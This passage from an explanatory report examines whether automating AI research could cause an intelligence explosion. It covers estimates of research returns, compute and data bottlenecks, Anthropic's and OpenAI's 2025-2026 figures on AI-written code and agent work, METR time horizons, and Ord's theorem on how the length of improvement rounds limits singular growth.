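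The same correction reverses the result of the worked example. λ falls from 1.40 to about 0.47, well below β, and each doubling of software quality takes about 46% longer than the last. After a first doubling of 4.5 months, the next two would take roughly 6.6 and 9.6 months. The same historical data can imply either a tenfold acceleration or a gradual slowdown, depending on how much clever researchers can make up for missing compute.

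Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily compute can replace labour, based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution (σ), is the percentage by which a company increases its compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. When σ is above 1, labour and compute can largely replace each other, and an explosion is possible if r is above 1. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress. A software explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers could have set it off without AI.

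Whitfill and Wu ran the calculation in two ways, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. The compute version measures research compute by how much arithmetic it can do and gives σ = 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are good substitutes. The frontier version measures it by how many experiments it could run at nearly the size of the company's largest training runs, and gives σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

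The versions give different results because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the price of a large experiment rose faster than wages. The companies used far more compute per employee as it became cheaper, which looks like they were substituting it for staff. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that experiments of nearly that size became more expensive despite the cheaper compute. The companies kept paying for them, which suggests that they couldn't replace such experiments with more staff.

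Neither version has good enough data to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the frontier estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the frontier equation, so the very close fit they report is weaker evidence than it looks. In the compute version, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. That change crosses the threshold, although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar.

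If experiments stay the same size, better software keeps compute from running short, because each experiment then needs less of it. Doubling efficiency gives a company twice as many experiments as well as twice as many artificial researchers, and the condition for an explosion is once again that r exceeds 1. But if experiments have to grow with the largest models, better software doesn't prevent the shortage, because companies will also use it to train still larger models.

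Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and might learn to do it better. Josephson (2025), in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?*, reports less encouraging research from his group at the University of Chicago, which found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and confirm. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much they discover. Doing this at the largest scales would require enough compute for a leading training run, which few organisations have.

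AI progress could also speed up considerably before compute limits it. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a formula in which σ is about 0.83, so that labour and compute are complements. With today's compute and an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers, software would improve about 30 times faster, so a year's progress would take about 12 days. Under this formula the acceleration couldn't continue indefinitely, but for a while it could still be an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

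Data may run short too. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning can partly make up for this where a computer can check the results, as in AI research when an AI can try a change and measure the effect. Biology often requires slower tests in the physical world. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add that human labour could run short if AI can help with only part of the research.

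### More copies or more capable systems

The standard model adds up researchers as if they differed only in how much they produce. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford. It also implies that enough copies of a weak model would equal a strong one. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

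If only efficiency improves, a company gets more and more artificial researchers, but they all fail at the same tasks, which people still have to do. With Tadepalli's central value for how well work on one task can make up for work on another, AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise total research at most about sixfold, even with unlimited compute. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks, and the artificial workforce never grows. An explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough. Each has its own version of r, and whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the lower of the two.

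Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research labour, 0.86 a year. These are continuous rates, equivalent to growing about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold each year. The result is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), which is barely enough for acceleration.

The estimate for capability is less direct, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more compute. From the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's test, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that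 only people could do before. The resulting value is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

The figure for capability is probably less reliable, even though it is further above 1. Evaluators chose METR's tasks to test AI systems, and the mix of long and short tasks at an AI company may be quite different. If the company has many more projects that take months, each doubling of the horizon automates less of its work.

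To account for uncertainty in all the inputs, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the input ranges are based on thin and inconsistent historical evidence.

Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Measurements of that rate differ more than tenfold. Prices for open models at a fixed score on a science test suggest that better algorithms cut the cost of running AI about 3.2-fold each year. But a study that retrained older designs found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 appear only at large scale. Gains that apply at any scale improved efficiency about 2.6-fold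 over that period, or 9% a year. If the 9% rate describes progress with a fixed stock of chips, efficiency is growing far too slowly for a software explosion.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the problem Whitfill and Wu raise would add to these conditions. The model also assumes that research is never fully automated, and it treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient. Including compute for experiments would make an explosion less likely, while correcting the other two simplifications could make it more likely.

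### From returns to calendar time

The value of r alone doesn't determine how long an explosion would last, which also depends on how fast software is improving at the start and how much room it has to improve. Davidson and Houlden combined r with guesses about both. They thought that, after AI takes over AI research, software could become between a million (10⁶) and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before nearing its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

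These limits also matter for the claim about a fraction of a second. In the example by Chan and colleagues, the next doubling takes about 15 hours once software is a million times better, and about seven seconds once it is 10¹⁶ times better. So even with the most generous limit, and with r staying at 1.39 throughout, software would reach that limit before its doubling time fell below one second.

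The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, divides the takeoff into stages instead of depending on a single value of r. The first stage is a "superhuman coder" that can do all the programming in AI research. The forecasters estimate how long people would need to get from each stage to the next without AI's help, then shorten that time according to how much AI has sped up research. If a stage would take people five years and AI makes research five times faster, it takes one year, or less if the speed-up grows along the way. Their median estimate for the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year, with wide margins. This method avoids the problem of counting researchers, but the human times are guesses about work that nobody has done. The group's later AI Futures Model puts more of the process into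 equations and treats research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running, separately from coding.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, consider hardware research as well as software research. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, automating both fast enough could cause an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. The paper gives conditions for explosive growth but no basis for estimating how many months it would take.

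The table below shows, for each value of r, the time until software improves ten times as fast as it does today. The times follow the method of Chan and colleagues, with a first doubling of 4.5 months and β set to 1.01, except in the row for *AI 2027*. The times leave out the initial jump in the workforce, and only one row allows for a shortage of compute. Because every calculation starts at today's pace, no value of r could give a time below about four months. The last column shows how much software would have to improve by then. For Tadepalli's central value this is about 10¹⁴-fold, which may be more than the limits allow.

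| Estimate | r and its range | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) | 9 months (5 months to 7 years) | 13-fold |
| Chan and colleagues, average of three fields | 1.39 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) | 2 years (8 months to never) | 6,400-fold |
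| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 2.6 years (5 months to never) | 90,000-fold |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) | 7 years (6 months to never) | 10¹⁴-fold |
| Eth and Davidson | 1 to 4 | 5 months to never | At least twofold |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, chess | 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12) | Never (4 years at the top of the range) | Not reached |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models with fixed compute | 0.63 | Never | Not reached |
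| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | Not used | About a year from superhuman coder to superintelligence | Not given |

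## What laboratories and evaluators have measured, 2025 to 2026

The estimates of r mostly describe what would follow if AI did all AI research. By autumn 2026, AI was doing a growing share of that research, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both published figures on the size of that share. The companies measured their own staff and models, so outsiders have mostly had to work from the published figures.

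### Code written by AI

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Later that year, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the prediction had probably not come true, even when charitably read as being about Anthropic's own code. By January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide share at 70% to 90%. In May Anthropic reported a share of more than 80%, up from low single digits before it released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025.

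The May figure counts only lines that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude and that engineers merged into the shared code the company runs on. The true share may be higher, because the records miss some of Claude's lines, and some of the lines not attributed to Claude came from ordinary programs rather than people. Company leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, but it includes scripts and experimental code. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed either figure, because outsiders can't see the code.

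In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure measures lines of code, not their quality.

Redwood Research guessed that having AI write 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as fast, rather than ten times as fast, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code that has very little value. For example, an engineer who would never have spent two days making a chart of the project's tasks will ask Claude for one.

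### From eight times the code to less than twice the pace

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times the code might mean for research as a whole. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. His simplest calculation goes like this:

1. A researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and writing. If β is the share of working time that went into code before AI, then output = code^β × other work^(1 − β).
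2. Kwa sets β at one half. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times.
3. AI progress also depends on compute. Kwa borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress varies as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Researchers who get 2.8 times as much done then speed up progress by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8 times.
4. To double the overall pace, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

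Code may be a poor substitute for thinking, but this hardly affects the second step. When Kwa varies how well code substitutes, researchers' total output stays at roughly three times the old level. If it substitutes poorly, researchers who code faster move their time to other work, so they must be coding more than 20 times faster per hour to merge eight times as much code. If it substitutes well, they spend nearly all their time on code and need to be only about four times faster.

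The quality of the code matters more. In an early 2025 METR experiment, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, although the margin of error was wide. If Claude's code is longer by the same factor, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and researchers are only about twice as productive. Kwa considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. By his formula, that would make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, so a year's worth would take a little over seven months.

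This agrees with what Anthropic has reported about itself. In the April 2026 safety report for its model Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, the company said it was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace due to AI, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. Four months later, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the pace had doubled. Anthropic has not published its method for judging the overall pace, so Kwa's estimate is only a rough check on the company's assessment.

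Staff give much higher numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's early-2025 experiment gives good reason to doubt such answers. It randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task, and they believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but METR later found that it couldn't run the same kind of experiment again because developers were so unwilling to work without AI.

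METR raised the problem with surveys when it reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about automated research. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. METR's review is one of the few outside reviews of a company's reasoning on the subject, but it covers only models up to Claude Opus 4.6.

### Work that waits for people

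Anthropic has already run into the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad described, which computer scientists know from Amdahl's law. Claude writes code faster than people can check it, so changes wait for human review, even though an automated reviewer now reads every one.

More recent figures from Anthropic, which Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reported in October 2026, suggest that the problem is widespread. In March 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) worked more total hours than Anthropic's staff for the first time. By August, the agents that employees directed personally were working six times as many hours as the employees. But those agents spend about 80% of each session waiting for a person to answer, decide or approve something. Setting up and supervising AI also accounted for 22% of these sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% in autumn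 2025. Without the waits, an agent would finish its session in a fifth of the time at best, so reducing the need for people could still speed up the work a lot.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company set the goal, chose the measurements and judged the result itself. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had done less work in total than the staff.

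The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those where it couldn't tell. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI also had far more compute by then, so it is hard to know how much of the increase came from AI. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers. Its next goal, as Fortune describes it, is a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision, which OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028.

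Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI R&D Claude leads. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the figure on 17 September. Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completes by itself with only high-level human supervision, and put the share in March at 1%. None of the work that Anthropic rated was fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is probably too large to be explained only by how those models rate work, but the exact share is less certain than a two-digit figure suggests.

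### Tests of research skill

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

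This is the most dramatic of the published results and the easiest to misread, because the factor depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Anthropic warns against reading it as the speed-up of a real training run. The comparison between models is still useful because they all started from the same code. It shows that AI has become very good at a task with a fixed goal and a result that a computer can time.

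*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains why such gains can produce a short spurt and then stop. If a piece of code already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Or suppose training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, and further improvements to the cheap process barely reduce it until the other process improves.

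Anthropic tested a different skill, choosing what to do next, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude only what came before and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the suggestion with what the researcher did. Mythos Preview's suggestions beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. However, the researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases, and in 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time.

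Anthropic also gave a team of agents a whole research problem, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, which is the step that matters most if a company uses AI to improve its next model.

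Results elsewhere are just as uneven. An automated system has written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, but GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days, as Chan and colleagues report. Cunningham and colleagues found the same split in the companies' own safety reports, where the models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but pass few of the complex debugging tests.

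### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The measure is useful because METR does not sell models. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic says the time it takes for the horizon to double has fallen from seven months to about four.

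METR found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the time horizon can no longer show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down with the newest models.

The fall in doubling time from seven months to four was a real acceleration, but AI doing its own research probably didn't cause much of it. The rise from four minutes to an hour and a half took about four and a half doublings, or one every 2.7 months. The rise from there to 12 hours took three, or one every four months. The faster growth came in the year to March 2025, when Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code for most of that year. Three values from one company's models are too few to show that growth then slowed, but they don't show it speeding up as Claude took over the coding.

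*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a general model with a "reproduction number" that works much like r. When the number is above 1, each improvement helps enough with the next to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Progress can still be rapid when the number is below 1, for example if companies keep adding compute. The number can also pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

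A longer horizon doesn't translate directly into faster research. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that would take a person 12 hours. If a project needs five such tasks in a row and nobody catches the failures, it succeeds about 3% of the time, so people have to spend time checking the work. The 12 hours are the person's time, so the horizon doesn't measure how long the model works or how often it improves.

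### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI's help is already strong enough to keep accelerating progress without any growth in staff or compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and their test multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The calculation then has these steps:

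1. Algorithms have recently become about three times as efficient each year, and research effort has also about tripled each year. The return to research is therefore about 1, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency has to double research effort to keep progress from slowing.
2. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
3. Those 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort, which means that each point must raise it by roughly 15%.
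4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no proven benefit for engineers. If staff are now four times as productive, as they said in Anthropic's poll, each point has raised productivity by about 9%, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4.

Nine is less than 15, so they conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself. Productivity would have needed to rise about ninefold over those 16 points to meet the threshold. The fourfold figure comes from a survey and is very likely too high, so the result looks fairly safe at first sight.

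But a few reasonable changes to the inputs reverse that result. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has algorithms improving tenfold a year, counting every part of the training process. If that is right and research effort still tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight, each of those would have raised productivity by 19%. The gains may have been larger in the later points, because by Kwa's account Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. But if researchers' productivity rose 2.5-fold, as Kwa estimates, instead of fourfold, the same calculation gives only about 12% for each of the last eight points.

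Other evidence raises the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute that runs coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than threefold a year, each unit of it has achieved less than the calculation assumes. So the conclusion that the loop falls short is probably right, but it isn't secure. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough. They think the effect of each extra point is increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

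The index shows little sign that the self-improvement loop has become the main driver of progress. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Together with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, that should add 16 to 18 points a year by the same formula. Anthropic's models gained 10 to 14 points a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, depending on the later model's release date. This compares two models from one company, not the best in the industry at each date, but self-improvement isn't needed to explain growth at that rate. Chan and colleagues similarly describe progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady.

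An acceleration could also be real but narrow. AI might get much better at making algorithms more efficient, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at choosing research directions or at most jobs in the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. A narrow one would show up in speed tests long before it showed up in economic output.

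### Days, weeks or months

The table gives the time each of the main measurements took to change, and the doubling time this implies.

| Measurement | Change | Period | Doubling time | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person at Anthropic, compared with its old level | 2.5 to 8 times | Two quarters | 3.6 months | Kwa worked from the published figures |
| Speed-up in Anthropic's training-code test | 3 to 52 times | 11 months | 2.7 months | None known |
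| Share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | 1% to 26% | 5 months | About a month | None known |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding models | 100-fold | 6 months | About 4 weeks | None known |
| METR's time horizon for Claude models | 1.5 to 12 hours | A year | 4 months | METR is an outside evaluator |

The two shortest doubling times, about a month each, are for how much companies use AI, which a company can increase quickly by giving existing models more work. Both usage figures are shares, so neither can keep growing at this rate. The share that Claude leads would pass 100% if it doubled twice more. Measurements of what AI can do have doubling times of about three to four months, and even these may partly reflect bigger compute budgets.

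Individual tasks have sped up far more. When a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the single setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days. But no published measurement shows a model, or a company's overall research, improving greatly within days or weeks, let alone seconds.

Rankings of models can change overnight, which sometimes looks like a sudden jump. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. A ranking changes when a company releases a finished model or an evaluator publishes its score, but the improvement happened earlier, during development and training. Anthropic's own charts, for example, include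 results from Mythos Preview from a period when only Anthropic's staff could use it.

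## Why the length of each round decides the speed

The growth equation behind most estimates of r assumes that every improvement in AI software immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, somebody first has to build the improvement into a new system and put that system to work. In August 2026 Ord examined intelligence explosion models that include this delay. He found that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the length of each round of improvement shrinks towards zero quickly enough, and that the size of the gain in each round hardly matters.

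### From a smooth curve to a staircase

The usual equation has the form

dA/dt = k × A^p

where A measures the AI's capability or efficiency, k is a constant, and p sets the strength of the feedback. (Ord writes r for this exponent, but it is not the returns to research effort.) As Moravec found, A grows exponentially if p is 1 and becomes infinite at a fixed date if p is even slightly larger. The version that Chan and colleagues use has p = 1 + λ − β, which is 1.39 with their numbers. Their r is also about 1.39, but only because β happens to be close to 1.

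Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker and sends the sound back louder each time. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of about that length. Those steps are so short that a smooth equation describes the howl well enough, but in AI development a step may last months or years.

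To model the steps, Ord replaces the smooth equation with a rule for each round:

A after the round = A before the round + f(A before the round)

Here f is the gain, which can depend on A in any way. Suppose the gain is A² and A starts at 2. The smooth equation with this gain reaches infinity after half the length of a round. The rule for rounds gives 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 after the first four rounds. These numbers grow faster than any exponential, but each is finite. If all rounds take the same time, only finitely many fit before any given date, so A never reaches infinity.

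### Ord's theorem

Rounds don't have to take the same time, however. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ the gains they bring. Ord's theorem is that A passes every finite level before a fixed date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows past every limit.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. He calls the second the boundlessness condition.

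The proof has three cases. If the lengths have no finite total, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed ceiling however many rounds there are. If the lengths have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by the time the total length has elapsed, and A passes every finite level by then.

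Singular growth is therefore impossible if rounds have a minimum length. If no round can take less than a minute, for example, at most 1,440 fit into a day, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

Rounds that keep getting shorter aren't enough, either. Ord contrasts rounds that shrink as 1/n with rounds that shrink as 1/2ⁿ, where n is the round number. The table shows both in years.

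| | Round n takes 1/n of a year | Round n takes 1/2ⁿ of a year |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 1 year | 6 months |
| Tenth round | 5 weeks | 8.6 hours |
| First round shorter than a second | About the 32-millionth, after nearly 18 years | The 25th, within the first year |
| Time needed for infinitely many rounds | Infinite | 1 year |

Only the second pattern meets the Zeno condition, but rounds in the first also become shorter than a second. A process can therefore have sub-second rounds without completing infinitely many of them in a finite time.

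Huge gains can't make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. Ord gives two examples, which are easier to picture in years. In the first, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it reaches 2 after a year, 8 after a year and a half, and 2,048 four months later. Three months after that, it has 620 digits. In the second example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, so A has gained about 2 after four rounds.

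Only the second example is singular, but it takes about a century to reach infinity, and A barely moves for most of that time. The first would seem far more explosive to anyone living through it. The theorem establishes whether growth reaches infinity, which is a different question from how much AI could improve within a year or a second.

### Short doubling times with long rounds

Doubling time can't replace generation time in the theorem, because it combines the length of a round with the size of the gain. Suppose every round takes exactly three months and squares A, which starts at 2. The first round doubles A once, the second twice, the third four times, and the 24th about 8.4 million times. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, so the average doubling time in the 24th round is 0.94 seconds. The AI still changes only once every three months, and six years have passed. (A would by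 then have about five million digits, so this is purely an illustration.)

If the doubling time shrinks toward zero, growth is therefore faster than exponential, but it does not necessarily become infinite in a finite time. For that to happen, the time each step takes must shrink toward zero, because no single step can be infinitely high.

### Improvements that take effect late

Ord's model has one round of improvement follow another, but a real company works on many improvements at once and introduces them at different times. In the October preprint *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a model that allows for this, in which software improves continuously but each improvement adds to the research workforce only after a fixed delay. They prove that any fixed delay prevents infinite growth, whatever the value of r.

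Their reasoning resembles Ord's. With a delay of three months, the workforce in each three-month period depends only on software that existed when the period began, so both the workforce and the progress it can make are finite.

The delay also slows growth long before software quality would become infinite. With Chan and colleagues' numbers and no delay, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, and software quality becomes infinite at 19 months. With a three-month delay, reaching the tenfold pace takes about four years. Software becomes 10¹⁶ times better late in the fifth year, when its quality is doubling about once a week. Without the delay, it would double about every seven seconds at that level.

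The delayed model is probably too slow, because every improvement in it is delayed by the full three months. A company can rewrite a scaffold without waiting for a training run, and the proof doesn't cover systems in which some improvements take effect at once. Growth in the delayed model is still faster than exponential. Once it is well under way, the total number of doublings itself doubles about every 6.4 months.

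### The one-second test

In Solomonoff's four-year series, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. The 26th takes 1.9 seconds and the 27th takes 0.94, so computers would have to become 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times faster before a doubling took less than a second. That is about twice the factor by which transistors per chip grew between 1972 and 2022.

In the example by Chan and colleagues, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, or about 11.8 million seconds, and each later one takes 2^−0.39 times as long as the last. After n doublings, the next therefore takes

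11.8 million × 2^(−0.39n) seconds.

The time per doubling falls below one second once the number of completed doublings, n, exceeds 60.2. The 62nd doubling is therefore the first to take less than a second, at about 0.8 seconds. When it begins, software has already improved by a factor of 2⁶¹, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

The result depends heavily on r. The table repeats the calculation for other central estimates, with β again at 1.01.

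| Assumption | First doubling | Doublings before one takes less than a second | Improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's series | 2 years | 26 | 67 million |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models, r = 1.89 | 4.5 months | 27 | 130 million |
| Chan and colleagues, r = 1.39 | 4.5 months | 61 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision, r = 1.26 | 4.5 months | 90 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Davidson and Houlden, r = 1.2 | 4.5 months | 117 | 1.7 × 10³⁵ |

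Davidson and Houlden put the upper limit on software improvement at 10¹⁶-fold. This limit is far too small for their own value of r and about 230 times too small for the example by Chan and colleagues. Only the estimate for language models falls well below it.

Some limit must exist, because a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, but nobody knows where it is. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of its authors called the paper's limits "especially speculative". They came from asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain, then having others review the answers. The author accepted that a much wider range would be reasonable, with more weight on very dramatic explosions. So the limits make a one-second doubling time unlikely at r = 1.39, but they don't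 rule it out.

Better hardware would leave more room for growth. *Three types of intelligence explosion* suggests that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before it reached physical limits. This is more than the factor of 2.3 × 10¹⁸ in the example, but it depends on new chips, which usually take years.

The equations behind the table also leave out the length of each round. In the example by Chan and colleagues, the third doubling takes about 2.6 months, which is less than a three-month training run. If every improvement needed such a run, the smooth equation would be misleading almost from the start. To match the equation's pace, AI would have to find improvements that work without a new training run, or make much larger gains in each run. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that long training runs could limit the pace even if the capability gap between generations grows.

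### Room for an enormous gain

Ord's theorem doesn't rule out a takeoff that lasts less than a second. Suppose no round can be shorter than a twentieth of a second, and each makes the AI eight times more capable. Singular growth is then impossible, but ten rounds fit into half a second and multiply capability by about a billion. A single half-second round with the same total gain would be just as fast.

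Each round must take some minimum time, because even one operation on a chip takes time. This rules out infinite growth, but a chip operation takes only about a billionth of a second, so many rounds could still fit within a second. Ord thinks the practical minimum is much longer for most kinds of improvement. He considers it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero, but he argues from plausibility and doesn't measure any. The theorem can't provide that measurement, so the sub-second claim depends on how short a useful round can be on real machines.

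### When infinity is harmless

Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, engineers often rate a machine by the average time between its failures. If an AI's reliability on some set of tasks reaches 100%, that average becomes infinite, but the AI has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, which contained an infinity at the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came only from the choice of coordinates.

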